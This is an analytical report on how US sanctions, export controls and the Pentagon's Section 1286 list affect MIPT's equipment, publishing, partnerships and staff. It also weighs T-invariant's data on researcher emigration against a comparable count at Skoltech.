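Repairs may be a more serious problem than new purchases. A modern mass spectrometer usually needs replacement modules made for its brand, and often its model, so a laboratory cannot easily switch suppliers. After the manufacturers left, some of their engineers kept working independently, using leftover stocks of parts and parts taken from old machines. Chizhov expected the stocks to run out soon, if they had not already. An expensive instrument bought in 2019 might therefore work well for the first years of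 sanctions and then fail because one module could not be replaced, so a survey of equipment in 2022 or 2023 would have understated the damage.

Western reagents and materials still appear in Russian suppliers' catalogues, so some indirect purchasing evidently continues, but it is slow and expensive. One chemist waited a year for a reagent and by then had forgotten why he ordered it. Chizhov found a basic laboratory pipette for 53,100 roubles in March 2024 and recalled paying about 5,000 for a similar one in 2012. He attributes the tenfold rise to the cost of getting round sanctions, but much of it reflects the fall of the rouble, which lost about two-thirds of its value against the dollar between those dates. In dollars the price rose three- or fourfold, and ordinary inflation explains part of that.

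Some problems have nothing to do with sanctions. One of Chizhov's contacts went to install equipment at a provincial branch of a Moscow technical university and found that the building's wiring had burned out. He bought a cable at a hardware shop and ran it from the electrical panel himself.

MIPT probably has less trouble getting hardware and software than a provincial institute, because it is close to Moscow's suppliers and has billions of roubles in research income. It probably has more trouble than an equally rich university that is not on any sanctions list, because its listings make foreign sellers and banks more cautious. Both comparisons are inferences from general evidence, and a single well-documented case from an MIPT laboratory would be stronger evidence.

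### Substitutes from China and Russia

Chinese and Indian reagents often cost several times less than Western ones, sometimes ten times less. Chizhov's contacts disagree about their quality. A mass spectrometry specialist found that a Chinese plastic tube contaminated his sample so badly that the signal went off the scale. An Academy institute bought a Chinese nuclear magnetic resonance spectrometer, which identifies molecules with a powerful magnet, to replace a German one. The liquid helium that cools the magnet should have lasted at least three months but ran out in two weeks, and the manufacturer would not take the machine back. These accounts may overrepresent failures, because laboratories whose Chinese machines work have less reason to tell a journalist.

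Russian instruments exist mostly as prototypes. At a conference in autumn 2023, the same specialist saw a Russian mass spectrometer that turned out to be an empty case with spectra running on a screen. The company had built four working units. He was more hopeful about a design from the Russian nuclear university MEPhI, whose developers had built pre-production models but still had to test them thoroughly.

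Russian software for chip design is also at an early stage, at least for microwave circuits. The technology news site CNews reported that in September 2026 two Russian organisations, the National Computer Corporation and the research institute Progress, agreed to start a first pilot project to design such chips entirely in Russian software. MIPT was not a party to the agreement.

MIPT contributes to import substitution mainly through research on new kinds of electronics. On 29 September 2026 CNews reported that MIPT's Centre for Advanced Microelectronics would work with Shvabe, the optics holding of the state technology group Rostec. MIPT's scientists are to develop new materials, some with layers only a few atoms thick, and prototype components for low-power processors, memory and sensors. Shvabe is to adapt the promising ones for real devices and factory production.

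According to the technology site iXBT, Shvabe's companies Orion and Polyus already have base departments for MIPT students, and the new agreement between Shvabe and MIPT is meant to add specific microelectronics projects. The United States added Polyus and Shvabe's parent company, Rostec, to the Entity List on the same day as MIPT, so Shvabe is poorly placed to help MIPT obtain American equipment.

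MIPT signed a second agreement on 30 September, with the chipmaker NM-Tech in Zelenograd, near Moscow. According to CNews, the agreement will let scientists and engineers work together on specific technical problems. Vitaly Bagan, MIPT's vice-rector for research, signed for the institute, and NM-Tech's head of personnel signed for the company, which suggests that training or recruitment is part of its purpose. In July CNews reported that NM-Tech planned to start packaging chips (enclosing finished chips in protective cases) and had been trying to conceal its projects since 2022, so outsiders may find it hard to follow the results of the agreement.

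Both agreements are plans for joint work, and neither announcement reports a finished chip, a new production line or a machine that MIPT's laboratories can now use. Components built from layers a few atoms thick are still at the research stage worldwide, and a good prototype could take many years to reach a factory, if it ever does.

The wider Russian industry also still depends on foreign tools. A state centre in Zelenograd will make photomasks, the patterned plates that chipmakers use to print circuits. The centre has cost more than 31 billion roubles, most of it spent on foreign equipment, according to CNews' *Инвестиции в центр фотошаблонов в Зеленограде превысили 31 млрд рублей* (2026).

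In November 2026 the magazine Expert described the government's plans for a new national microelectronics company. The state electronics programme that will help fund it has a budget of 395 billion roubles for 2027 to 2029, but one specialist told the magazine that a complete Russian production chain would cost trillions. The company is meant to make chips with older, well-understood technology, which is enough for many industrial and military uses. The plan does not include the most advanced chips, with features of two or three nanometres, so even if it succeeds, MIPT's AI researchers will still need foreign processors for their most demanding work.

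## Publishing, collaboration and staff

An American journal can probably publish a paper by an MIPT scientist without breaking sanctions law. The exemption for existing "informational materials" covers books and journals, and probably published code. Congress added it in 1988 to the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, the legal basis for the SDN listing. The exemption does not cover work that an American helps a sanctioned body create or substantially alter.

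Peer review comes close to that line, because reviewers usually ask for changes. In 2003 the Treasury told the IEEE, an American engineering society with many journals, that it could print papers from Iran but would need a licence to edit them. After publishers objected, the Treasury ruled in April 2004 that the IEEE's peer review and copy-editing needed no licence. The ruling interpreted an exemption in the Iran sanctions of the same kind that applies to MIPT. A paper that MIPT's researchers finish themselves and a journal reviews in the usual way is therefore probably safe, but an American editor who rewrote it for them would be taking more of a risk.

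Export controls do not prevent normal publishing either. The EAR do not cover published research, or manuscripts that authors send to co-authors, editors or conference organisers to publish them.

An American publisher cannot accept an open-access fee from MIPT. Joint research may count as a prohibited service to the institute, even if publishing the resulting paper would be legal. The SDN listing blocks MIPT but not each of its employees, so a paper that an MIPT physicist writes with an American in a private capacity is less likely to breach sanctions than joint work on an MIPT project, though the boundary is unclear.

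American non-profits run NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the largest machine-learning conferences, so the SDN rules apply to the organisers wherever the conferences are held. Reviewing an MIPT paper resembles the work the Treasury allowed the IEEE to do, but registering its author is a service, and MIPT may be paying the fee. The organisers set their policies each year, so an MIPT author has to check the current one before submitting.

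Some accounts describe American law as stricter than this. Orlova (2026), who heads T-invariant, writes in *Transformation of Science and Education in Russia under Sanctions 2022–2026* that a listing brings "a prohibition on publishing work with their authors". T-invariant's *New “Undesirables”* likewise treats leading journals as closed to scholars who keep a formal affiliation with a sanctioned organisation. Both overstate the law, but they may be closer to what authors experience.

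### Journals and the substitute affiliation

BlackSeaNews reports that a former head of an MIPT laboratory told T-invariant that, in his own experience, it had become much harder to publish with an affiliation with an institution on an American or European sanctions list. In T-invariant's *Scientific Front* (2026), an anonymous researcher who studies Russian universities' international work described open bans at some journals and unspoken ones at others, especially for authors from sanctioned universities. The researcher also said that the bans were "not total" and that Russian publications in international journals had recently been increasing again.

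Publishers have a reason to be overcautious, because the Treasury can fine a company for an unintentional violation, while a journal loses almost nothing by turning away a lawful paper. But an unspoken ban is hard to prove, because good journals reject most submissions. Acceptance rates for similar papers from MIPT and from an unlisted Russian university would be much better evidence than two interviews.

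Separately, about fifteen publishers, including Elsevier, Springer Nature and Wiley, announced on 31 March 2022 that they would stop selling to research organisations in Russia and Belarus. Russian institutions also lost their subscriptions to the databases Web of Science and Scopus that spring, as Orlova recounts. These changes made it harder to find and read papers at every Russian university, listed or not, but did not in themselves stop Russians from submitting papers.

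The best evidence that MIPT's name causes trouble is that its own documents provide for another affiliation, the "Moscow Center for Advanced Studies", for use when authors cannot name MIPT. BlackSeaNews describes the centre as a virtual organisation with no website or public information. In late summer 2026, 28 of the 250 researchers T-invariant found still at MIPT were declaring themselves members of the centre.

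The substitute name still begins with "Moscow", so it would hardly help with an editor who refused all Russian authors. It would help mainly with journals that accept Russians but are reluctant to publish work from MIPT. Its use therefore suggests an effect of the institute's sanctions listings, or at least of its reputation, and not just of the war. However, only 28 people, or 11% of those who stayed, used the name, and the count does not show how often they did so or whether a journal had first rejected them under the real one.

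The substitute name does not change anyone's legal position, and the SDN rules still apply if MIPT is a party to a transaction. An editor who has never heard of the centre may not notice the link to MIPT, which is presumably why the name is used. Readers also can no longer see where the authors did the work.

### The Pentagon research list

The Pentagon's research list puts pressure on MIPT's possible partners. Section 1286 of the US defence authorisation act for 2019 requires the Department of Defense, now also called the Department of War, to name foreign institutions that it considers a threat to the research it funds. *FY22 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* (29 June 2023) has about nine Russian entries, of which MIPT is the only university. At that stage the department only advised caution in dealing with the listed institutions.

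The version of 23 July 2026 is much longer and is backed by a funding ban. The US Department of War's *Fiscal Year 2025 Lists Published in Response to Section 1286* names MIPT among 33 Russian entries. From the 2026 fiscal year, which began in October 2025, the department may not fund fundamental research at a university if the work involves collaborating with a listed institution or using its equipment. The ban "extends to all employees of such institutions", which could mean employees of the American university or of the listed body. However, the document's next paragraph warns that working with any individual affiliated with a listed body is a "compliance risk" and may hurt a researcher's chances of federal funding.

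Staff at the Higher School of Economics, a Moscow university also on the list, told T-invariant that they had been able to work with Western universities as private researchers by leaving out their employer's name. Omitting or substituting an affiliation is little use with Pentagon-funded American researchers, who now have to ask where a Russian colleague works, regardless of the affiliation on the paper.

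The US Department of War's *The Department of War Releases Updated List of Foreign Institutions* justifies listing all 130 institutions, in China, Russia and Iran, by saying that they engage in activities that make the misuse of American research more likely. It gives no separate evidence about MIPT, so the list adds little to the earlier allegations of military work. MIPT was not a new target in 2026, as it is not among the seven new Russian entries identified in the USC Office of Ethics and Compliance's *Department of Defense (DoD) 1286 List* (2026).

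In August the US Department of War ordered thirty leading research universities to review their ties with institutions on the list within two weeks, according to Times Higher Education's *Threat to US-China partnerships ‘damaging for both’* (2026). The department announced that the universities had to audit their foreign collaborations and end problematic ones to remain eligible for federal research money.

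The University of Illinois strongly encouraged staff with collaborators anywhere in Russia to check the list and contact its research security office before going ahead. Anton Kapustin, a physicist at the California Institute of Technology, told T-invariant that American universities would "think twice" before admitting a doctoral student who had written papers with people at MIPT, because they might be unable to pay the student from federal grants. He acknowledged many uncertainties in this prediction.

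Many American partnerships had probably ended long before this. In June 2022 the White House told federal agencies to wind down cooperation with Russian state research institutions, and the EU had already removed Russian state bodies from its research programmes in April. Those decisions also affected Russian universities that were not on sanctions lists.

MIPT is isolated from the West but has since built ties elsewhere. Orlova counts more than 35 active agreements since 2022 in fields such as AI, quantum technology and materials science, and presents them as part of Russia's turn to China. MIPT has run joint degree programmes and opened joint laboratories since 2024. It has also had a student exchange with Indian institutes of technology since January 2025, and has negotiated over joint AI degrees with the Mohamed bin Zayed University of Artificial Intelligence in the United Arab Emirates.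 The number of agreements is a poor measure of research quality, and some may have led to little actual work.

### Where MIPT's researchers went

In November 2026 T-invariant published a study of 577 researchers who had worked in five MIPT schools, the institute's large faculties, at the end of 2021. It traced where they had gone and compared their publication records, using Scopus for recent papers. At least 129 had emigrated (22%), 158 had moved to other Russian institutions (27%) and 250 remained at MIPT (43%), according to a Moscow Times report on the study reposted by BlackSeaNews.

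Those figures leave 40 people unaccounted for. The summary includes no explanation, but T-invariant probably could not establish where some of them worked, and others may have died or held two posts. The emigrants' share is between 22% and 29%, depending on how many of the 40 went abroad, so the headline's "quarter" is a fair approximation.

Of the 129 emigrants, 25 went to Germany, 21 to the United States, 17 to Britain and 16 to Switzerland. Two schools, the Landau school of physics and the school of biological and medical physics, accounted for 98 of them. These figures don't show whether staff at those two schools were more likely to leave, because they don't account for the size of each school.

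The emigrants had stronger publication records. Their median number of citations was 1,090, against 391 for the researchers who stayed in Russia or at MIPT (the summary is unclear on which). Their median number of papers was 57, against 40, and their median h-index was 18, against 11. An h-index of 18 means a researcher has 18 papers with at least 18 citations each.

About 40% of the researchers who remained at MIPT had no paper indexed in Scopus from 2024 to 2026, compared with 12% of those who emigrated. A former laboratory head cited by T-invariant blamed publishers' fear of a sanctioned university. The summary includes no response from MIPT or any publisher.

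### How much of this the sanctions caused

Much of the difference between 40% and 12% may have existed before anyone left. Citations and h-indexes build up over a career, so few people could have gained such a lead in four years abroad. More likely, researchers with strong international records found foreign jobs more easily, and they would probably have published more in 2024–2026 wherever they worked. Checking this would require the share of each group that published nothing in an earlier period, such as 2019–2021. If the stayers' share was already near 40% then, the sanctions explain little of it.

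The way T-invariant found people may also have widened the gap. Emigrants who kept publishing are easier to trace, through their new affiliations, than those who left research. If all 40 missing researchers had emigrated and published nothing, the share of emigrants without a recent paper would be about a third, not 12%. That is an extreme assumption, but it shows how sensitive the comparison is to a few dozen people.

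Some of the researchers who stayed may also be doing work that they cannot publish. According to T-invariant, MIPT is to receive 830 million roubles in 2026 for projects that combine drones and AI, the largest grant of its kind. Researchers who move to such projects might produce fewer open papers even if every journal were open to them. Others may mainly teach, or publish in Russian journals that Scopus does not index.

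The war gave people many reasons to leave that were unrelated to MIPT's listings. More than 9,000 scientists signed an open letter against the war in February 2022, and security officers have since pressed signatories to withdraw their names, Orlova reports. Russia began mobilising reservists that September. In September 2026 The Moscow Times' Russian service reported that universities were failing to renew the contracts of scholars on unofficial lists of the disloyal, particularly at St Petersburg State University. MIPT graduates had also been leaving for foreign technology companies for decades, so some of the 129 might have left even without the war.

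A scholar can have more than one reason to leave. An academic quoted by The Moscow Times (2024) said that scholars changed affiliation both to escape possible repression and to get easier access to equipment, international projects and publishing. A sanctions listing could make the reasons related to access stronger at MIPT than elsewhere without being the main reason anyone left.

The 158 who moved within Russia are in some ways more revealing than the emigrants, because changing employers in Moscow removes MIPT's name from a researcher's next paper but doesn't get them away from the war, mobilisation or the security services. If most of them went to unlisted institutions, that would suggest the listings mattered. But the summary doesn't include their destinations, and some movement is normal at any university over nearly five years.

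T-invariant made a similar count at Skoltech in *From Boutique Research Institute to Science Strike Force*, starting with 358 researchers who worked there in 2020–2021.

| Position in 2026 | MIPT, 577 researchers | Skoltech, 358 researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Same institution | 250 (43%) | 141 (39%) |
| Abroad | At least 129 (22%) | 121 (34%) |
| Elsewhere in Russia | 158 (27%) | 63 (18%) |
| Other or unknown | 40 (7%) | 33 (9%) |

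The last row for Skoltech consists of 26 people whom T-invariant could not trace, six with posts both there and abroad, and one who had died. The proportion at MIPT is similar, which makes it more plausible that most of the missing 40 are also untraced.

Skoltech appears to have lost far more people to other countries than MIPT, even though MIPT had been under American restrictions for longer, but most of the difference may come from Skoltech's international staff. Of its 51 foreign researchers, 37 left Russia. Of its 307 Russian researchers, 84 left, or 27%, which is within the possible range for MIPT. Skoltech's Russian researchers also differed from MIPT's, since Skoltech paid professors at least 500,000 roubles, against a standard 150,000 to 200,000 at MIPT, and had closer ties to foreign universities.

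Whether staff went abroad also depended on their field. At Skoltech's centre for oil and gas recovery, only seven of 36 did. Nearly everyone there was exposed to the sanctions, so the low figure suggests that job prospects strongly influenced who left.

A listing may also keep some people in Russia. T-invariant reports that a Skoltech affiliation on a CV now makes it extremely difficult to find work in Europe or the United States. MIPT's emigrants evidently found jobs there, but many may have left before employers became this wary. The same listing could push one researcher to leave in 2022 and make it harder for a colleague to follow in 2026. A count of emigrants would not separate the two effects.

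Both institutes are on the SDN List, so comparing them cannot show what would have happened without being listed. The nuclear university MEPhI would be a better comparison. It also has military ties, but T-invariant could not find it on any country's sanctions list. If a similar share of MEPhI's researchers had emigrated or stopped publishing since 2021, MIPT's own listings would look much less important than the war and the countrywide measures.
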